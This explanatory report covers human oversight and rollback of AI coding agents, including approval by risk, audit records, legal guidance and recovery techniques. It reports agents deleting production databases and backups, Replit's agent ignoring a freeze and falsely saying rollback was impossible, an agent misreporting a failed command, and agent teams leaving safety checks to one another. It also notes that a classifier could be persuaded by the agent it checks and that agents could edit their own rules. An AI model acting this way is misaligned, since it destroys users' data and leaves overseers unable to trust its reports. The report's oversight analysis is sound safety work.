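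Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, told Nolan that, without that review, Claude Code had erased his live website and a database with years of course data. He was using the agent to update the site from a new laptop, where a small setup mistake caused the tools to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help. He later blamed the decision to let the agent both make the changes and carry them out, which had removed the checks in between.

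Auto mode also lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, because people can review those edits later through version control. That is reasonable for the order form, since changes to it reach nobody until they are merged and deployed. It is less reasonable for AGENTS.md because, as Anthropic describes the rule, an edit to that file could also skip the check, and the next session in the same folder would start with the edited version before anyone had reviewed it.

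### Approval by risk

A team whose members can't give every change proper attention can decide which changes need it. The Claude Code team described its system for doing this in October 2026. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and the team wants most pull requests to need at most one person, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

Before a person looks at a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and an agent that hasn't seen the author's reasoning reviews the change. CI then runs its own checks. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns the change a risk level, which determines how many people must approve it, according to @IT.

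| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that stay switched off until someone enables them | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and system prompts | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

A second classifier can still send a change to a human reviewer when the change's risk level doesn't require one. After approval, a merge queue tests the change again. Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first, and a staged release follows.

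Anthropic hasn't published the share of changes at each risk level, but if 70% were low risk, 25% medium and 5% high, 1,000 changes would need 350 approvals instead of 1,000. At 30,000 changes a day, this would cut the number of reviewers needed from 310 to about 110, or let all 310 spend 14 minutes on each change they review instead of five.

Automatic review needed some tuning. On one pull request, agents went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. About 59% of the lines the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was mostly finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

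### What the fall in reverts shows

Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. This is encouraging evidence that merging with less human review doesn't necessarily lead to a rapid rise in bad changes, but it doesn't show that the approval system caused the improvement.

There was no comparison group, so other changes over the same months could have lowered the share of pull requests reverted. Better models would write better code under any review system. If agents submitted more small edits to documentation, which teams rarely revert, the share would fall even if risky changes were no safer. The share also leaves out faulty features that the team switches off without reverting the code, and faults that nobody has noticed yet. The number of reverts can rise even as the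 share falls. If a team goes from 1,000 pull requests with 2% reverted to 2,000 with 1.2%, its reverts rise from 20 to 24.

A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that the classifier marks as low risk to a human approver, then compare the faults found in the two halves over the next few months. This would isolate what human approval adds. The classifier also needs testing. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a first phase that partly tested its classifier. A model labelled every pull request as low or high risk while the merge rules stayed the same, so the team could examine the labels before relying on them.

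Vercel also decided beforehand to end the experiment if the share of reverted changes exceeded 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. Setting limits early makes them harder to argue with later, though this revert limit would let the share almost triple before it ended the experiment. The Claude Code team watches revert and incident rates but has no automatic rule that tightens approval when they rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved.

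### How a risk label can be wrong

Riskier changes get human approval only if the classifier labels them correctly. If it marks 2% of the 300 riskier changes in every 1,000 as low risk, six unidentified changes go through without the approval they should have had.

Labels based on the type of change are especially easy to get wrong. An edit to AGENTS.md looks like low-risk documentation, but it changes what every later agent does. Buenahora, whose employer Cortex sells software for engineering teams, suggests that purely mechanical changes such as new library versions can rely mostly on existing tests. But the same article describes a major library upgrade at the software company Tealium that halved performance, which only a week of load tests revealed.

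A better test is how many people a mistake would affect and how easily the team could reverse it. Buenahora cites a framework by Hartwig Grabowski that takes this approach. It requires a human decision for changes to public interfaces, but not for internal changes that are easy to undo. At the shop, fixing a typo on the help page is low risk by both measures. Removing the database column that holds delivery notes may take only one line, but it should never count as low risk because it loses data.

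The author of a change shouldn't be able to influence its risk label. Auto mode's classifier isn't given Claude's messages, because Claude could use them to persuade it to allow an action. A risk classifier could similarly ignore the pull request's description and judge only the code. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the rules that define the risk levels.

Anthropic advises others to be more cautious than it is itself. *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval before merging, and the review product Anthropic sells posts findings but can't approve a change. A company without Anthropic's staged releases and automatic reviews has good reason to follow this advice instead of copying Anthropic's own practice.

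### The sign-off rule reported at Amazon

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, news reports said that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off changes made with AI help. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, where the Kiro outage had happened.

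According to Nolan, internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was gone before the meeting about the outages. This suggests that somebody at Amazon saw AI as part of the problem, but doesn't show that the sign-off rule existed.

Such a rule is cruder than basing approval on risk, because it depends on which tool the author used. An AI-written typo fix would go to a senior engineer, while a handwritten database migration would not. The rule could also have missed the wiki incident unless the engineer had thought to declare the advice as AI help.

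Senior engineers would soon run out of time, too. Suppose 40 engineers each make ten AI-assisted changes a week, and five seniors have to approve them. Each senior gets 80 changes, which take 20 hours a week at 15 minutes each. That workload encourages the quick approvals that make a signature worthless. Still, a clear advantage of the rule is that everybody knows who made the decision.

### A named owner and a record

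A company can get that advantage without sending everything to senior staff. The Claude Code team's norm is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it breaks, and in incident reviews the team asks which layer of checks should have caught the fault rather than whom to blame. Open-source projects are moving in a similar direction. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their policies generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and a person to be accountable.

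Ownership is hard to enforce if nobody can tell who did what, as when an agent works under an engineer's login. For the encrypted copy of the orders database, the shop would want a record more like this:

```
request     encrypt orders-db (engineer, checkout team)
actor       agent run 8841; model, harness, AGENTS.md versions
credential  orders-db-repair, expires 15:00
change      plan 8841-3: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy
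checks      CI passed; no database deleted or replaced
approval    owner of orders-db, 14:02, plan 8841-3 only
```

If this change turns out to be faulty, the shop can use the actor line to find every other change made by the same version of the agent. The approval lapses if the agent revises the plan. The shop should keep the record where the agent can't write to it, to prevent log tampering like that in the Hugging Face break-in.

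A named owner also needs enough time to review changes and the authority to reject them. If one person is named as the owner of 80 changes a week, the organisation knows whom to blame when something goes wrong, but the changes are no safer.

### Agents that leave the checking to one another

Teams of agents can have the same problem with responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

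The instructions set two conflicting goals for the program, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many sepsis cases and overspending.

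Programs written by teams of agents tended to miss more sepsis patients than programs written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the size of a model's gap on one task doesn't predict its gap on another.

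Records of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Each agent had its own module, but the harm did not lie within any single module. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, though the link was much weaker on the recommender task.

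Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the written requirements alone.

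Some of that gain may come from extra caution rather than better checking, because a program that treats more patients catches more sepsis and costs more. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, on tasks designed so that no solution could satisfy both goals. The result is still a warning for any system with many layers of automatic review, because each reviewer can leave a fault for the next to catch. The shop could have one agent test the whole order process, from the form to the courier's label, and make a named person responsible for acting on its reports.

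### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, for judging people's creditworthiness, and as safety components in critical infrastructure such as power or water supply. A coding agent that edits an online shop's order form normally isn't high-risk. If the shop used an AI system to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that system probably would be, whether a person or an agent had written it. The oversight duties would then apply to the credit system, not the coding agent.

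Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which is close to what Anthropic's testers displayed. The article doesn't require human approval of each decision, except for some systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

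Other articles require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

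In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The framework recommends deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments. It also recommends monitoring and logging what agents do, and checking periodically whether human oversight still works. The shop could test its oversight by including a fake request to delete the orders database among the real requests and seeing who approves it.

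## Undoing what an agent has changed

Even careful reviewers will approve some bad changes, which the organisation then has to undo. No single kind of undo deals with everything a bad change can do. Suppose an agent's new version of the shop's order service goes live at noon, and it applies discount codes twice, wipes the delivery notes on older orders and emails customers the wrong delivery dates.

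### Reverting, restoring, compensating and repairing forward

Reverting the code puts the previous version back, so no more customers get a double discount. The shop has to restore the delivery notes from a saved copy, because they are data and reverting the code doesn't bring them back. Neither step recalls the emails, so the shop compensates by sending a correction.

The shop could also repair forward, which means leaving the new version in place and releasing another change that fixes it. It has to do this if the new version also moved all the notes to a new table, because the old code would look for them in the wrong place and reverting would break the order page. Otherwise, reverting first is usually safer because the team has already seen the previous version work. A fix is another new change, and it may be written by the same agent that misunderstood the problem.

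The thing to undo may be the agent's own state, a task it left half finished, or an effect outside the company.

An agent's own state consists of its conversation, its notes and the files in its workspace. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) recommends storing the conversation separately from files and running programs, for instance in an append-only log. However an organisation stores these parts, it has to restore them all to the same point in time. If it restores only the files, the agent continues from a conversation about edits that no longer exist.

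A half-finished task can leave data in a state that neither the old nor the new code is designed for. If a shop's agent is converting 500 addresses to a new format and stops after 310, the shop has to either convert the other 190 or change the 310 back, and either way it needs to know which addresses were converted. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests leaving such critical steps to a fixed script. As it runs, the script can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact opposite of each operation.

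Effects outside the company, such as a card payment or a courier booking, aren't in the shop's backups at all.

### Finding out whether an action happened

An agent needs to know whether an outside action happened before it can sensibly undo or repeat it. Suppose a shop's agent asks the payment provider to charge a customer £40. The provider takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. This looks like a failure to the agent, and if it tries again, the customer pays £80 in total.

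*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when the confirmation of a completed action goes missing. Each agent did a business task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once without the confirmation. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the cases where they had succeeded normally, they succeeded in only 46.7% when the confirmation was missing. Agents that simply tried again repeated an outside effect in 53.3% of all trials.

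The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent sends with a request and reuses when it retries. A provider that has already processed that number returns the earlier result instead of charging twice. In the three tasks where the service supported such keys, agents using them always recovered and never duplicated an effect. In five others, the service did nothing to prevent duplicates, and retrying duplicated the effect every time, with or without a key. Recovery therefore depended at least as much on the service as on the agent. The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, though Sah and colleagues found the same kind of gap in commercial models.

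### What makes a change reversible

A change is reversible if four things are true:

- Something saved the earlier state before the change.
- The agent can't delete or alter the saved copy.
- The organisation can restore the copy before the damage becomes too great.
- Restoring it doesn't destroy anything valuable that came later or depends on the change.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. Jacobs points out in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same volume as its live data, so one command removed both.

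The time it takes to recover data matters. At 200 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte backup takes nearly three hours to restore, and the shop is closed until it finishes. Recovery may also have to meet a fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season that took months to edit. Even if the editors can redo that work, they can't do it in the few weeks before release.

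People tend to overlook the last condition, because a restore can succeed technically and still lose a day's business.

### Version history and its limits

Git reverts a commit (a saved set of edits) by adding a new commit that makes the opposite edits. The faulty commit stays in the history, so the team can still examine it. If later commits have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict and somebody has to decide what those lines should contain.

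Reverting a change doesn't produce a conflict if the later work that depends on it is in other files. Suppose an agent adds a function that formats delivery notes, and another agent then uses it on the packing slip. Reverting the first change removes the function, and packing slips stop printing. A revert therefore needs the same tests as any other change, even when it seems urgent.

An agent can also destroy the version history. In one benchmark task in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent must remove leaked passwords from a repository's entire history and recover colleagues' lost work. That work survives only in old commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords means discarding commits of that kind, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently erases the work.

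Replit is a platform where users build and host applications with an agent. According to its *Disaster recovery*, it automatically keeps a second copy of each application's Git history in case the original is damaged, and updates the copy whenever the agent changes code or the user deploys. The second copy gives the best protection if the agent's own credentials can't be used to overwrite it.

### Feature flags

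A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. The new code and the old code are both in production, and the program checks the setting each time:

```
if flag "delivery-notes" is on:
    show the form with the note box
else:
    show the old form
```

If the note box causes trouble, someone can restore the old form within seconds by changing the setting, without reverting a commit, waiting for CI or disturbing the 50 other changes released the same day.

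Anthropic relied on flags when Claude made more than 3,000 changes to speed up claude.ai in August 2026. According to Help Net Security, engineers put the risky changes behind nearly 200 flags in two weeks and had removed more than half of them by the end. Anthropic says none of the changes caused a rollback or an incident that affected customers. It's hard to know how much the flags helped without a comparison, because people also approved every change and Claude watched each deployment.

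Removing flags promptly is important because each one doubles the number of possible versions of the program. Ten flags that are independently on or off allow 1,024 versions, and no team tests them all. The old path can also stop working if nobody runs it for months, and the team would discover this only when it needed to switch back. Switching a flag off also does not undo what the new code did while it was on, so any notes that the note box saved in a damaged form would stay damaged.

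### Staged release, with numbers

In a staged release, the shop compares the new version's error rate with the old version's before it sends more requests to the new one.

Suppose a large shop handles a million requests an hour and 0.1% of them normally fail. A faulty new version raises that to 0.3%.

| Share on the new version | Requests an hour | Normal errors | Errors with the fault | Extra errors |
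|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

If it takes an hour to notice the fault, the staged release spares customers 1,980 errors.

The smaller sample takes longer to reveal a fault, though. In ten minutes at 1%, a sound version would produce fewer than two errors on average, and the faulty one would produce five. A rule that withdraws the release at five errors would catch the fault in only 56% of ten-minute periods. With a sound version, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of periods, or four times a day. Over a full hour, a limit of 20 errors would catch the fault 98% of the time and raise a false alarm about once in 290 hours. These figures assume that errors occur independently. At full release, the fault would be obvious within a minute or two, but it would cause 33 extra errors per minute.

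A small company can't copy these percentages. If it gets 1,000 requests an hour, a 1% release receives ten of them, and the same fault would cause one extra error every 50 hours. It would learn more by starting at 20% or 30%, or by giving the new version to its own staff.

Anthropic gave the riskiest speed-up changes to employees first, as it usually does with changes to Claude Code. Willison reports that the Claude Code team releases only the features that employees keep using, so this early stage tests whether a feature is useful as well as whether it works. But employees aren't typical customers. They may all have fast computers, and perhaps none of them lives in the region where the courier's prices are missing.

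Releasing a new version to 1% of customers limits the damage to those customers only if the version can't harm data that everyone shares. A version that wipes delivery notes, for example, could wipe all of them while serving a single request.

### A database error made at 14:00 and found at 16:00

There are two main ways to restore a database to an earlier state. The first is to load a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole database at one moment. Taking a snapshot every midnight is simple, but restoring it after an afternoon error loses all the changes made since then. The second, replaying a log, is more precise. The database records every change and its time in a log, so the shop can start from last night's snapshot, apply the logged changes in order and stop at any chosen minute.

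Suppose a shop's AI agent runs a script that erases the delivery notes on 9,000 open orders at 14:00, and somebody notices at 16:00. By then the shop has taken 240 new orders, and 30 customers have written new notes on older ones. Returning the live database to 13:59 would bring back the 9,000 notes but delete the 240 orders and the 30 new notes. The payment provider would still have the money for the deleted orders, and the shop wouldn't know what to send those customers.

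It's better to repair the live database from a copy:

1. Stop the script and withdraw its credential.
2. Load last night's snapshot into a new, separate database.
3. Replay the log up to 13:59, so that the copy contains the day's work but not the error.
4. Find the orders whose notes the script blanked, and copy their old notes into the live database, except where a customer has since written a new one.
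5. Check the totals: 8,970 notes restored, 30 newer notes kept and 240 new orders untouched.

Neon, a database company that Replit uses, can shorten steps 2 and 3. It keeps a history of all changes and can open a "branch" of the database as it was at a chosen moment, without copying the data. Changes to the branch don't affect the production database.

Some uncertainty remains even with a perfect log. A customer who opened an order at 15:10 and saved it with the note still blank may have wanted no note, or may not have noticed it was missing. Some parcels also left the warehouse without instructions between 14:00 and 16:00. Somebody has to call the courier about those, because no database operation will help.

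Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, wouldn't have helped here because it applies only to an agent's deletion requests, and this script overwrote the notes.

### The Replit incident of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. Fortune reported at the time that the agent deleted the application's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the database held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze depended entirely on those instructions. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development and customer versions of the application shared a database.

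The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback wouldn't work. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. Replit told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated", or made the statement up without knowing. Replit's explanation fits the evidence better. By SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups, so it may have made a false statement about recovery because it didn't know the answer, not because it meant to deceive. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* calls the affair a storm in a teacup and blames Lemkin for believing the agent. That is hard on a customer who had no obvious reason to expect the platform's own agent to be wrong about it, but Lemkin came to a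 similar view and told Fortune that the right response next time would be to challenge the claim.

The deletion turned out to be reversible, since a saved copy had survived and restoring it worked. The weak point was that the customer relied on the agent to find out whether recovery was possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several safeguards within days. One was to give every application separate development and production databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that this was in beta and would reach all users within weeks, and that Lemkin would receive compensation. Replit also improved its restore function, had the agent search the documentation before answering questions about recovery, and promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. Separating the databases gives the strongest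 protection because it works even when the agent is wrong. Searching the documentation makes a wrong answer less likely, but users still rely on the agent for the answer. SaaStr remained worried that a freeze was impossible to enforce.

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can currently restore a production database to any second within a set window, seven days by default. The restore replaces the live data, and afterwards users can restore to an earlier point but not a later one. In the 14:00 example, a shop on Replit should therefore save the afternoon's orders elsewhere before restoring the database.

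Users also have to restore code and production data separately, because restoring one never changes the other. The agent creates snapshots, called checkpoints, as it works. To return both code and data to the same earlier time, a user has to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. Replit's guides conflict on whether a rollback also restores the development database. *Data recovery* says it does, whereas *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says it does so only if the user selects that database. The confirmation dialog lists what will change, so users should read it before rolling back.

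### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

Research has paid little attention to undoing agents' changes. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey of agents with lasting memory. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software, says the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, not from production.

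*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), one of the more rigorous designs, is a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud software without human help. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and, if necessary, undo the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents are limited to read-only commands.

STRATUS measures how bad things are with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines:

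severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state and the score. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands, and each one that changes something goes onto a stack, together with the state it changed. Afterwards STRATUS measures the score again. If the score is the same or lower, the repair stays. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands on the stack, starting with the most recent.

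The score may rise during a repair, as in these examples from the paper:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
| Upgrade it to a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

STRATUS blocks any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

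In a test with 13 repair problems and the model GPT-4o, STRATUS, which can undo a failed attempt and try again, solved nine (69.2%), and the best competing agent solved six. STRATUS solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could try again but not undo the failed attempt. Most of the benefit of retrying therefore came from restoring the original state before each new attempt. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large enough to take seriously.

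The results on another benchmark, where STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, deserve less weight. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that in eight of them the artificial fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, so the agent succeeded by restarting programs one at a time. They acknowledge that this may not work on real faults such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

STRATUS guarantees only that the severity score won't end up higher than it started. A repair that replaces the shop's order database with an empty one could clear every alert and lower the score, so STRATUS would keep it. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a measure of lost data to the score, such as a sudden fall in the number of stored orders. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the same parts of the system during the repair. STRATUS makes its own agents take turns, but customers can still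 change the system by placing orders.

### Rewinding an agent without losing what it learned

AgentRewind applies a similar idea to the agent's own state. It saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point and write itself a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note.

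In one test task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files had been damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones.

- An agent that simply carried on recreated damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
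- An agent that started again from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs. It restarted 26 times, and its last attempt met 8 requirements.
- An agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the tool, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all 10.

On all 82 tasks in the benchmark, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it carried on and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

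| Version of AgentRewind | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent whose conversation is rewound while its files stay as they are does worse than one that never rewinds, because it is wrong about the state of its workspace. An agent rewound without a note about what went wrong also does worse, because it is likely to repeat its mistake. Replit's rollback returns the agent's memory to the checkpoint too, so users should tell the agent what went wrong before asking it to try again.

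The gain of almost 26 points probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves from tasks in which mistakes are often hard to reverse, and after each submission the agent learned which requirement it had failed. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it cannot undo anything the agent sent over a network.

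After an agent rolls back a failed attempt, only some of what it learned is still true. Suppose the shop's agent adds a database column, discovers that the courier's test system rejects emoji, and then rolls back. The test system still rejects emoji, but the column no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores lessons about how the environment behaves separately from statements about its current state. A rollback keeps the lessons and reverts the statements along with everything else.

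In one system, an agent needs approval from a separate reviewer, also a language model, to roll back its work. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals in case the agent fails to detect that it is stuck. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest point before the cause of the failure appeared, to preserve as much good work as possible. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other approaches.

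### If everything can be undone, is approval unnecessary?

Approval takes time, so when changes really are reversible, it is often better to let agents act freely and undo whatever goes wrong. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes to the wording and layout of its site, and ten of them are faulty. If each faulty change takes two hours to find and revert, fixing them all takes 20 hours. Approving all 1,000 changes at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and approvers would still miss some of the faulty ones.

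The argument fails when "everything" includes changes that only seem reversible.

Messages are the clearest example of a change that can't be undone. Vanlightly notes that once the wrong person has read an email, nobody can make it unread. Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to reverse. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would let the shop cancel mistaken ones, but only if a person or program checks them in that time.

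Leaked data can't be recalled either, although some leaks can be repaired. If an agent publishes a password, the shop can replace it, making the old one useless. If the agent publishes a list of home addresses, the shop can take the page down but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

An agent that can delete backups can make a recoverable system unrecoverable. If it deletes a database's last backup to save storage costs, nothing appears to break until the next fault, when the data can't be restored. Agents shouldn't have permission to delete backups at all, and a person who wants to delete the last good copy of something should need a colleague's agreement.

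Some faults are found only after the means of undoing them has expired. For example, an agent's change might undercharge tax by a penny on certain orders, and an accountant might notice three weeks later. Replit's default recovery window would have ended two weeks before that. A longer window wouldn't help much, because a shop that takes 1,500 orders a day would have to give up more than 30,000 of them to return to its earlier state. It has to fix the current system instead and pay the missing tax. Staged release doesn't catch this kind of fault, because undercharging by a penny raises no errors.

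An agent's altered memory combines several of these problems. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that the courier accepts 250 characters. Another agent copies this into a plan, and a third writes a test based on the plan. If somebody then deletes the original note, the plan and the test are still wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore count a record as recoverable only if the organisation can also reverse whatever came from it, including the decisions it affected. They also warn that an attacker can plant a false memory in an ordinary session and have it take effect long after the session has ended.

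A more defensible rule lets an agent make a change without approval if the organisation has practised undoing that kind of change, would notice a fault while the change can still be undone, and can accept the harm done in the meantime. Under this rule, an agent could change the colour of the order button but not email all customers, because sent emails can't be reliably recalled.

### Who should be able to trigger a rollback

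Who or what should be allowed to roll back a change depends on what the rollback would destroy. Switching off a feature flag or stopping a staged release loses almost nothing, so anyone on duty at the shop should be able to do it without asking, as should an automatic rule based on the error rate. If the rule triggers by mistake once a week, customers see the old form for an hour that week.

Restoring a production database can erase hours of orders, so it should require someone who is responsible for the data and knows what has happened since the restore point. Replit requires only edit access to the database and, for daily backups, typing the word "restore". This is reasonable for a small team where one person does everything, but in a larger company many people can edit data without knowing, for example, which orders have shipped since the restore point.

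Agents should be free to rewind their own workspaces, where a mistake wastes only their own time. For live systems, they should be able to request a rollback but not decide on it, because an agent that is wrong about what it did will undo the wrong things. Vanlightly describes a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful, and each file it then tried to move was lost. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.

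The decision can still be automatic if something outside the agent makes it by a fixed rule, as the severity check in STRATUS does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways for an outside controller to intervene: rollback, pausing an agent, referring a decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, altering an action and postponing an action.

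The power to roll back can also be abused, and Ding and colleagues list it as a new target for attackers. Restoring last month's version of a system can bring back a security hole that the team has since closed, or a password that it has withdrawn. It can also erase evidence of what somebody did. The shop should keep its list of withdrawn credentials and its record of agents' actions where a rollback can't change them, and log each rollback and who triggered it.

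Whoever has the authority must also be able to use it without the agent's help. The shop could cut off all its agents' access one weekday morning and ask the engineer on duty to recover yesterday's orders into a spare database, using only the written instructions. The shop would then find out before a real deletion if recovery takes five hours or if the instructions rely on asking the agent.
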